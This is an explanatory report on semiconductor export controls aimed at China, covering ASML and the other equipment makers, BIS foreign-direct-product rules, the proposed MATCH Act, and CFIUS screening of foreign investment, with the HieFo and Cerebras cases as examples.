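A factory builds a chip in layers, repeating a few steps many times. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and an etching machine removes material according to the pattern. Other machines clean and inspect the wafer between steps. A factory that lacks any of these types of machine cannot make the chip.

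ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these are immersion machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML and Nikon of Japan make them. A chipmaker can get finer patterns from an immersion machine by exposing the same chip layer several times, though this costs more and spoils more chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, SMIC uses ASML's NXT:2000i class of immersion machine and a Nikon model on its 7-nanometre lines.

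Etching and deposition machines have more suppliers. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Tokyo Electron in both markets. ASM International of the Netherlands and Kokusai Electric of Japan also make deposition machines.

What a government can do alone depends on how many companies supply the machine. The Netherlands can keep EUV machines out of China by itself because the only company that makes them is Dutch. The United States cannot do the same for most etching machines, since a Chinese factory that loses Lam as a supplier can often turn to Japan's Tokyo Electron.

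### Two suppliers and one customer

Suppose two countries each have one company that makes a certain etching machine, and a Chinese chipmaker will buy from either. If both countries sell, each earns $4 billion. If only one country sells, it earns $7 billion, because it picks up most of the other's orders. If neither sells, both lose the income, but Chinese chipmaking is delayed, which each country values at $6 billion. One supplier is enough to equip the chipmaker, so there is no delay unless both stop.

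| | Country B sells | Country B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A sells** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 0 |
| **Country A stops** | A gets 0, B gets 7 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Whatever B does, A does better by selling. A gets 4 instead of 0 if B also sells, and 7 instead of 6 if B stops. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both stopped.

The result would be different if each country valued the delay at $8 billion. Each would then prefer to stop as long as the other did, and would need only some assurance that the other would keep its word. Persuasion can raise the value a government places on the delay by convincing it that the danger is greater than it had thought.

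A penalty can also change the result. With the original numbers, suppose A has already stopped selling and can penalize B $2 billion for selling. B would then get $5 billion from selling and $6 billion from stopping, so it would stop.

The example treats a country as a single decision-maker. In practice, the toolmaker earns the income while the whole country gets the security, so a company free to decide for itself would sell in every case.

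### Persuasion from 2019 to 2024

American persuasion first succeeded with EUV machines. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The United States could not easily have blocked the sale on its own, because the machine had too little American content to meet the de minimis threshold. Because ASML was the only supplier of EUV machines, American officials had to convince only the Dutch government.

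Governments usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that maintains common lists of arms and dual-use goods. The lists are not binding, and members apply them through their own laws. Members can change the lists only by consensus. Russia is a member, so after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it could block any addition its opponents wanted.

In 2024 Britain, France, Japan, the United States and others responded by adopting similar national controls on items such as quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, without waiting for the group. BIS added a licence exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them too.

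The American rules of October 2022 restricted exports of American chipmaking machines to China's advanced chip plants and limited the help that Americans could give those plants. The Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023 and introduced their own controls later that year.

| When | Government | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines for China, by withholding a licence |
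| October 2022 | United States | American machines and American help for advanced chip plants in China |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of machine, including some for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's more capable immersion machines and some deposition machines |
| October 2023 | United States | More types of machine, and two older ASML immersion models if they were going to advanced plants |
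| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two older ASML models |

The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 do not name China. They require exporters to apply for licences, and the national government decides each case. BIS had claimed jurisdiction over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, by reducing the permitted share of American content to zero, with an exemption if the exporting country controlled them itself. Once the Dutch government did so, partly in response to American pressure, ASML applied to The Hague for licences instead of Washington.

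Chinese chipmakers used the years of negotiation to stock up. China accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's total net sales in 2022, 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024, according to the company's annual reports. Part of the rise came from earlier Chinese orders that ASML could fill while other customers were delaying theirs. But Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. By that estimate, most of the machines arrived after the Dutch had begun to control immersion machines.

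China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. It was 29.1 percent in 2025, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of total sales in 2026. Other press figures differ, partly because ASML publishes two measures. Its quarterly breakdown by region covers only machines, and China accounted for 23 percent of machine sales in the third quarter, according to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Total sales also include servicing and upgrades, which made up €3.3 billion of the €11.7 billion that ASML (2026) reported for that quarter. The company forecasts total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026,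 so a 20 percent share would be about €9 billion.

### Exempting governments that adopt the same rules

The United States tried a different approach against Russia. In February 2022 BIS issued two FDP rules, one for a wide range of listed goods going to Russia and one for almost anything going to its military. It exempted exports from countries that had committed to substantially similar controls. The exemption at first covered 32 countries: the 27 members of the European Union plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand.

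The exemption gave a government a choice between licensing its own companies and having BIS do it. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so its manufacturers faced having to apply to Washington for permission to sell to Russia. Within days, the South Korean government announced matching controls and obtained an exemption. By April the list had grown to 37 countries.

This clearly succeeded in getting governments to adopt similar rules, but it did much less to keep the goods out of Russia. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had replaced many of the direct sales. But Russia paid more for the goods it got. The Bank of Finland found that the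 prices of controlled goods from China rose 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers.

The export controls on Russia are only a partial guide to controls on chipmaking machines. A trader can hide thousands of chips in ordinary shipments, but ASML makes only a few hundred lithography machines a year and its engineers install them, so diversion should be easier to prevent. Agreement among governments is harder to reach. The countries that joined the controls on Russia mostly wanted to punish it already and had little high-technology trade with it to lose, whereas China is one of the largest markets for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

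### The December 2024 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same approach to chipmaking in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies the rules by citing China's aim of building an "independent and controllable" chip industry that would serve its military. Companies had to comply with most of the changes by 31 December.

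The equipment FDP rule covers specified types of advanced machine, wherever they are made, if they are going to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The machine must also either meet the usual condition on inputs or contain a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so the rule covers almost any machine of the specified types going to those destinations.

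The footnote 5 rule covers more types of machine than the equipment rule, including more ordinary ones, but it applies only when the seller knows that a company marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List is involved. BIS initially applied the footnote to 16 organisations that it considered important to advanced chipmaking in China, including several SMIC companies.

BIS also removed the de minimis threshold for covered machines that contain an American-made chip. A single such chip now brings a covered machine under US export controls, whatever the chip's share of the machine's value.

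Exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, are exempt from the new licence requirements for foreign-made machines. The exemption recognised the controls that the Dutch and Japanese had adopted, though these were not identical to the American ones. Exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt.

(A smaller change concerns software keys, which unlock a program or a machine. BIS made clear that a key needs the same kind of authorisation as the software or hardware it unlocks, so a supplier cannot simply renew a Chinese factory's access to controlled design software.)

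### The same machine from Japan and South Korea

Consider an etching machine that sells for $5 million and falls under the equipment FDP rule. Its control board has one American-made chip worth $50, and the buyer is an SMIC plant with the footnote 5 mark. The American share is:

100 × (50 ÷ 5,000,000) = 0.001 percent

That is far below the usual 25 percent threshold, but under the December 2024 rules any American chip counts. A company shipping the machine from South Korea therefore needs a licence from BIS and can expect a refusal. A Japanese company shipping an identical machine from Japan needs no American licence, but must apply for a Japanese one if the machine is one of the 23 types that Japan controls.

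The South Korean company might replace the American chip with a Taiwanese one. That would avoid the de minimis rule but not the FDP rule, because the Taiwanese factory uses American equipment.

| Machine | De minimis rule | FDP rules | American licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped from Japan, American chip | Exempt | Exempt | No |
| Shipped from South Korea, American chip | Covered | Covered | Yes |
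| Shipped from South Korea, Taiwanese chip | Not covered | Covered | Yes |

The exemption depends on the country a machine ships from, so it can also help sales of machines that Japan does not control. American toolmakers complain about this gap, among others. A South Korean toolmaker has an even stronger reason to complain, because it faces a restriction that its Japanese competitor does not.

### Memory

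The same rules added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS measures it by memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (in gigabytes per second) ÷ area of the memory stack (in square millimetres)

BIS controls HBM stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.4. BIS noted that every type of HBM then in production exceeded the threshold. If a manufacturer has already packaged the memory with a processor, the thresholds for AI chips apply instead.

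Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. HBM falls under the same ECCN as AI chips, 3A090, so the advanced computing FDP rule covers it even when a South Korean company makes it. There is no exemption for countries with comparable controls. The United States had less need for one because there are only two main foreign suppliers, and both depend heavily on American machines.

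### The MATCH Act

The United States has not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking machines since December 2024, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Members of Congress from both parties responded in April 2026 by introducing the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill gives allied governments a deadline to match American controls and directs the Commerce Department to extend American controls to their machines if they miss it.

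The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has two main sets of restrictions. The first covers listed types of chipmaking machines anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The list initially includes all DUV immersion lithography machines and certain etching and deposition tools. Officials must add other types if those countries cannot produce enough comparable machines to meet 75 percent of their current demand. A machine counts as comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an, are exempt from these countrywide restrictions.

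The second set applies to particular companies. It covers plants that make advanced chips for Chinese owners, every Chinese maker of chipmaking machines, and all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers ChangXin and Yangtze Memory. For these facilities, the restrictions extend to almost any item that the United States could bring under the EAR, including foreign-made items with any American content.

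The company restrictions extend to any organisation that has a joint venture, joint research agreement or similar arrangement with one of the named companies. Read literally, this could include a European university with a Huawei research contract. Congress probably does not intend that, so the Commerce Department would need to interpret the wording more narrowly.

Servicing is a large part of the Senate bill. ChinaTalk explains that Dutch and Japanese companies may currently service machines in Chinese plants, including machines they could no longer sell there, whereas American companies may not do comparable work at advanced plants. The bill would require licences for repairs, software updates, calibration, training and remote advice at covered facilities, and the government would refuse them. Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing would affect the hundreds of machines that Chinese chipmakers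 already have.

### The deadline and the fallback

Under the Senate bill, the Commerce and State Departments would identify the covered machines and facilities within 60 days and immediately begin negotiating with supplier countries. By day 150, the Commerce Department would have to tighten the controls on American suppliers, and officials would have to certify whether each supplier country has matched the controls. If a country has not, they would have to certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would seriously harm American security. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if that country's government is taking concrete steps to comply.

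If officials certify that a country has not complied, the Commerce Department must control that country's machines. It could do so directly with an FDP rule, or it could restrict the American components that a foreign toolmaker needs. ASML makes DUV light sources at its Cymer subsidiary in San Diego, and the United States could allow their export only for machines that will not go to China. Restricting components has a stronger legal basis abroad, because a state can clearly control what leaves its own territory.

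The bill would also settle much of the argument over whether BIS can extend American jurisdiction under ECRA, because it directs the Commerce Department to "establish jurisdiction" over foreign machines. An American court would have little reason to reject a rule issued under the bill, but a Dutch court could still follow the reasoning of the Sensor case from the 1982 pipeline dispute.

The US House of Representatives began with a similar bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which had the same 150-day deadline and 90-day extension and named ten Chinese toolmakers in its opening findings. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then considered a replacement, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gives allies more time and is less strict on servicing.

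| | Senate bill | House replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| When the fallback applies | Officials certify that the country has not complied, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security | Automatically, unless officials certify that all supplier countries have complied |
| Applications to sell covered machines | Refusal | Presumption of denial |
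| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence required, with refusal | Licence required, with no set policy |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named, but covered if they make advanced chips in China |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House replacement is gentler in most respects, but its fallback controls are harder to avoid. Under the Senate bill, the duty to control Dutch machines arises only once officials certify that the Netherlands has not complied. Officials who want to protect the country could withhold that finding, though they would miss the certification deadline. Under the House version, the duty arises unless officials can certify that every supplier country has matched the American controls. The House version also bars the government from using the extension to accept weaker allied controls.

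The replacement text still lists all equipment under ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002, which include many kinds of machine besides DUV lithography tools, so it is broader than press accounts have suggested. Tom's Hardware described DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban left after the committee dropped a specific ban on cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* correctly reports that the replacement keeps the licence requirement for servicing but drops the presumption of denial.

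### Status in the defence bill

The committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its sponsors then tried to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains.

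Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that the three bills had changed very little. By 4 December Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether allies would get the Senate's deadline or the House's. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, but a headline published alongside Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* called support for this one tenuous.

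### The case for compelling allies

The sponsors' main argument is that American companies lose business under the present arrangement while China still gets the machines. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) says companies in allied countries replace American tools that the United States has blocked. It also says Chinese chipmakers get around restrictions on named companies through front companies and subsidiaries, which is why the bill applies its controls on some machines to all of China.

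John Moolenaar's House committee found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an Amuse on X opinion newsletter that opposes the bill. The figures show that the controls left much trade untouched. They are weaker evidence that allies were replacing American suppliers, because they include sales by the American companies. The difference in servicing rules is a better example of unequal treatment.

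The sponsors also regard the deadline as diplomatic leverage. Like the $2 billion penalty in the two-supplier example, it would make it costly for one country to keep selling after the other has stopped. The threat also has to be credible, and a law requiring the Commerce Department to act is more credible than a warning from officials who may change their minds.

Amuse on X argues that the same feature would weaken President Trump's position. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Jetten might offer to stop servicing the best machines at a few advanced plants immediately, in return for continued sales to older plants. Trump could prefer that deal to a broader restriction months later, but it would satisfy the bill only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls. This is a good argument against the strict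 equivalence test, but it is less persuasive against a deadline, since the Dutch would have less reason to make the offer without one.

### The Dutch, Japanese and industry objections

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that its focus was "on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed", as Zhang reports. The Netherlands already licenses its immersion machines and can refuse exports that it considers dangerous. Under the bill, Dutch approval would no longer be enough for a sale to go ahead. The Netherlands would have little discretion, because although it could adopt the controls itself, as the sponsors can argue, the United States would impose them if it did not.

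Japan has at least as much at stake commercially. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, and so does Applied Materials. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls on chipmaking machines further, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needed for cars.

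ASML argues that restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Hindustan Times gives this some support, citing an estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. But ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that major Chinese competition was still unlikely. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports that he thought restrictions would motivate China more but that it would still have "a very, very long way to go". If he is right, the bill's sponsors could accept some acceleration and still gain years of delay in lithography. ASML's argument is stronger for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are closer to their foreign rivals.

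Toolmakers also warn that losing Chinese sales would shrink their research budgets. This objection is weaker for ASML now than it would have been in 2024, because ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, and other customers could take many of the machines that China would have bought. But those sales could not replace the income from servicing machines in China, which IO+ puts at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.

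The hardest objection to answer is that a countrywide ban on immersion DUV machines would also reduce production of ordinary chips. The same machine can help to make a car's controller or, with repeated exposures, a Huawei AI processor. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers, and Hindustan Times expects supply to tighten if China cannot buy more DUV machines. A licence for a particular plant could allow ordinary chips and forbid AI processors, but only if officials could find out what the plant was making and whether the machine stayed there. A countrywide ban avoids that problem. The choice between licences and a ban depends largely on how well foreign governments can inspect Chinese factories, and there is little reason to think they can do it well.

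Critics suggest that if servicing were banned, Chinese companies would take apart machines that ASML could no longer maintain, hire ASML's local staff and copy what they could. But Chinese engineers can already study the machines they own, and a manufacturer would lose production by dismantling one. In the first few years, the ban would probably do more to reduce output than to help Chinese toolmakers, although the later effects are much harder to predict.

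ASML could also face penalties in China for obeying the United States. IO+ reports that decrees China adopted in 2026 allow heavy penalties for foreign companies that break a contract to obey another country's sanctions. If ASML had promised a Chinese chipmaker ten years of maintenance, it could be penalized for refusing to send an engineer, even if sending one would break American law.

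## The Emcore order and the G42 stake in Cerebras: American screening of foreign investors

Controls on chipmaking machines do not stop a foreign investor from buying an American plant that already has such machines. On 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a small Californian company, to give up a chip plant and related assets it had bought in April 2024 from Emcore, a maker of navigation equipment. In the White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, Trump cited credible evidence that HieFo, which a Chinese citizen controlled, might threaten American security.

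The plant, in Alhambra, makes chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light much better than silicon. Semtech (2026), the American chip company that later bought HieFo, uses them in lasers that send data through optical fibre within and between data centres. Emcore had already discontinued the business. It told investors that HieFo paid $2.92 million in cash and took on some liabilities. In return, HieFo got the equipment, the intellectual property and customer contracts from which Emcore had expected about $3.3 million in final orders. HieFo restarted production that August, according to PIC Magazine's *HieFo indium phosphide fab resumes production*.

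HieFo's two founders had worked at Emcore, one as vice president of engineering. The order did not name the Chinese citizen or explain the danger, as The Spokesman-Review's *Trump blocks chips deal, cites security, China-related concerns* points out. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* gives two risks, that HieFo could gain access to Emcore's intellectual property and expertise and that it could divert the supply of chips away from the United States.

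Emcore and HieFo signed and closed the deal on the same day without telling CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. HieFo filed only after an investigation by a CFIUS team that looks for unreported deals. According to Emcore's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*, HieFo then failed to resolve the committee's concerns about its ownership and control.

The order gave HieFo 180 days to sell. Until then, HieFo had to keep outsiders away from the plant's technical information and certify its compliance every week. CFIUS could object to any buyer, and HieFo had to transfer or destroy every copy of the intellectual property. Two months later, Semtech announced that it had bought all of HieFo for about $34 million, with CFIUS raising no objection. That is almost twelve times what HieFo had paid for the Emcore assets, although HieFo had spent nearly two years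 rebuilding the business. The deadline does not seem to have forced HieFo to sell at a very low price.

### From takeovers to small stakes

President Ford created CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu had tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. In 2007, after a dispute over a Dubai company's purchase of operations at American ports, Congress passed a second law that established CFIUS by statute and required more reporting to Congress. The committee now has nine permanent members, including the Commerce Department and the Treasury, which chairs it.

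Before 2018, CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as whether to close a plant or sell the business's patents. HieFo's purchase was a simple case of control because HieFo bought the business outright.

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 added some investments that fall short of control. They must be in a company that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of the following:

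- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat or observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone
- a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

A 2 percent stake that comes with a board observer seat can therefore come under review when a 9 percent stake without such rights might not. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from review of these non-controlling stakes, but not from review of deals that give them control.

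### When an export code makes filing compulsory

Most filings are voluntary. Parties file because a cleared deal is generally safe from later review, whereas CFIUS can review an unreported deal years after it closes. The 2018 law required filings for some deals, including many that involve critical technologies.

CFIUS counts an item on the Commerce Control List as a critical technology if the government controls it under a multilateral agreement, or for reasons of regional stability or covert listening. AI chips under 3A090 qualify because they are controlled for regional stability. The lightly controlled know-how under 3E991 does not, although it was enough to bring Seagate's disk drives within American jurisdiction. A company can therefore hold technology that triggers an FDP rule without being a critical technology business.

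The parties then have to determine whether the American company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor. They treat the investor as the end user, even if it does not plan to receive any technology, and go by its principal place of business. The same test applies to anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the investor's voting rights. If a licence would be needed for any of them, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. Most licence exceptions do not remove this requirement. The penalty for failing to file on time can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

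Suppose a Californian start-up designs an AI processor with a TPP of 6,000, which puts it in the upper tier of 3A090. The start-up has no other controlled technology and offers 8 percent of its shares to a foreign company.

| Investor | What it gets besides the shares | Can CFIUS review the deal? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati company without American approval to import AI chips | Board observer | Yes | Yes |
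| The same Emirati company | No vote, board role or technical information | No | No |
| German company | Board observer | Yes | No |
| German company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder | Board observer | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean company | Board observer | Yes | Apparently yes, since November 2026 |

The Singaporean investor has to file because of the country licence requirements of November 2026. With them, BIS appears to have widened compulsory filing for investors without any change to investment law. The German investor does not have to file, assuming the start-up has nothing else on the control list. Some advanced chip know-how needs a licence for nearly every country, and if the start-up held any, the German investor would have to file too.

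CFIUS does not give advisory opinions on whether a filing is compulsory, as Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* explains, so start-ups have to work this out for themselves. Even a start-up that has never exported anything needs to classify its technology before it can safely take foreign money.

### The review and the courts

The parties can file a declaration or a notice. A declaration is a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a decision with the information it has.

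A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation. CFIUS can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the president then has 15 days to decide. A case should therefore take at most 120 days, but the parties often get more time by withdrawing and refiling their notice with the committee's permission. The deadlines are also suspended when Congress fails to fund the government.

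CFIUS assesses the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the American business and the consequences if the investor exploited that vulnerability. If it finds a risk that other laws do not adequately address, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement. Such an agreement might limit access to technology, separate the two companies' computer networks or guarantee supplies to the US government. When CFIUS concludes that no conditions would be enough, most parties abandon the deal. If they do not, CFIUS can refer the case to the president, who can block the deal or order a sale.

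The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings, but not from considering whether the procedure was fair. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with two Chinese owners, to sell four wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government had violated the company's right to due process. The government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not review the security judgement, and the two sides settled the following year. A company in HieFo's position could argue that it never saw the unclassified evidence, but could not ask a judge to decide whether its owner was dangerous.

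### G42 and Cerebras

Cerebras, another Californian company, designs an AI processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer. In September 2024 it applied to sell shares to the public and disclosed that it had voluntarily notified CFIUS about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that planned to buy more than 22 million Cerebras shares. G42 also provided more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

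G42 had a minority stake in Cerebras, but it had previously had ties to China. American officials had reason to ask whether Cerebras's designs could pass through Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company that could not buy the chips itself.

Cerebras's original notice to CFIUS concerned voting shares. The company then arranged for G42 to take non-voting shares and argued that the purchase no longer needed a review. In March 2025 Cerebras was still waiting for the new administration to fill key posts and finish the review, according to a Reuters report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025). On 31 March the company announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee.

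Press accounts differ on what that meant. NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO* describes a clearance to sell G42 the shares, while EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* describes a purchase that no longer required clearance. Both could be true. Giving up votes weakens the case for CFIUS jurisdiction, but an investor without votes can still gain technical information or influence, so Cerebras had good reason to get the committee's agreement before selling shares to the public.

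Non-voting shares can also become voting ones. Each share of Cerebras's non-voting Class N stock, for example, converts into one ordinary voting share (Cerebras 2026). Under its rules on convertible securities, CFIUS considers how soon a conversion is likely and whether the investor controls the timing, so a company cannot put off a review just by delaying the voting rights for a few weeks.

The change in shares did not affect G42's importance as a customer. A buyer that provides four-fifths of a company's revenue can have more influence than a shareholder with a few percent of the votes, but CFIUS has no power over an ordinary purchase contract because it is not an investment. Export controls cover part of that gap by requiring Cerebras to get licences to send advanced processors to many foreign customers, but they do not prevent commercial pressure on what Cerebras designs next.

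In October 2025, six months after the CFIUS review ended, Cerebras withdrew its application to list, so the review cannot account for the whole delay. The company applied again in April 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026), and sold shares to the public in May.

### The cases of 2025

CFIUS handled 347 covered transactions in 2025, made up of 207 notices and 140 declarations. These are counts of filings, and some deals appear more than once. The National Law Review removes 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice and 37 notices that parties withdrew and refiled within the year:

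347 − 36 − 37 = 274

That is about the same number of separate deals as in 2024, and well below the 326 of 2022.

CFIUS cleared 67 percent of all cases in the first 30 or 45 days, excluding days when the clock was stopped. It cleared 92 of the 140 declarations, or 66 percent, compared with 78 percent in 2024. Of the 207 notices, 114 went to a full investigation. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because they and the committee could not agree on adequate conditions and three for commercial reasons.

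Deals with American critical technology companies accounted for 166 of the 347 filings, up from 150 in 2024. Japanese investors were involved in 20 of them, French investors in 16, Israeli investors in 15, and Chinese and Emirati investors in eight each. China had the most notices overall, 33, but refiling inflated that figure. With each deal counted once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led.

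Much of the burden of screening therefore falls on investors from friendly countries. The prospect of refusal probably also deters many Chinese buyers, and others may not report their deals. CFIUS identified thousands of possible unreported transactions in 2025 from sources such as commercial databases, press reports and tips. It looked closely at 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In 2024 it had opened 76 inquiries and requested 12 filings, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Releases 2024 CFIUS Annual Report*. The HieFo case came from this kind of search, and CFIUS and the president took 20 months to undo the purchase, which the parties had completed in a day.

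### Fewer conditions and a fast track

President Trump issued a memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, in February 2025. He told CFIUS to stop using open-ended mitigation agreements and to prefer specific steps that companies could complete by a deadline. He promised faster approval for investors from allied countries if they kept their distance from China and other adversaries. He also called for tighter restrictions on Chinese investment in American technology and on American investment in China.

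Mitigation agreements are expensive for both the company and the government. The company may have to pay for outside auditors and a security officer for many years, and the government has to check that the company complies. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, about half as many as in 2024.

In 2025 CFIUS cleared 15 notices on the basis of a mitigation agreement, or about 7 percent. The National Law Review compares this with 9.6 percent in 2024, 21 percent in 2023 and 23 percent in 2022. But the 2024 figure leaves out refiled notices. Leaving them out for 2025 as well gives a smaller decline:

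100 × 15 ÷ (207 − 37) = 8.8 percent

Trump's policy cannot have caused most of the fall, which came between 2023 and 2024, before he returned to office. That fits the view in Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends* that the policy has not yet meaningfully changed the committee's practice. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* attributes some of the lower mitigation figures to the gaps in government funding.

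Fewer agreements with CFIUS could help or hurt foreign investors, because a deal that would once have gone ahead with conditions might now go ahead without them or fail. Conditions are most useful for deals like G42's, where the investor is acceptable but its access to the technology may not be. If officials become reluctant to impose conditions, investors will have more reason to limit their own rights in advance, as G42 did by giving up its voting rights.

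The Treasury launched its fast track in 2025 as the Known Investor pilot programme. The programme collects detailed information about frequent investors before they have a deal to report, which should save CFIUS time on questions such as who owns them and what ties they have to China. Officials still have to assess the American company and the rights the investor would get, which differ in every deal.

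### Secrecy and politics

The security case for screening is strongest for risks that export controls do least to address, such as the risk that HieFo's owner would drop American customers or close the plant. American intelligence agencies also consider it extremely likely that foreign governments will use a range of methods to obtain critical American technologies, but much of the public evidence for this concerns espionage and hacking, which CFIUS cannot prevent.

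Congress requires CFIUS to report every year on whether any country has a coordinated strategy to buy American critical technology companies. For 2025, CFIUS said it could not give even a meaningful summary without revealing classified information. The public therefore has no official answer to one of the main questions in judging whether such screening is necessary.

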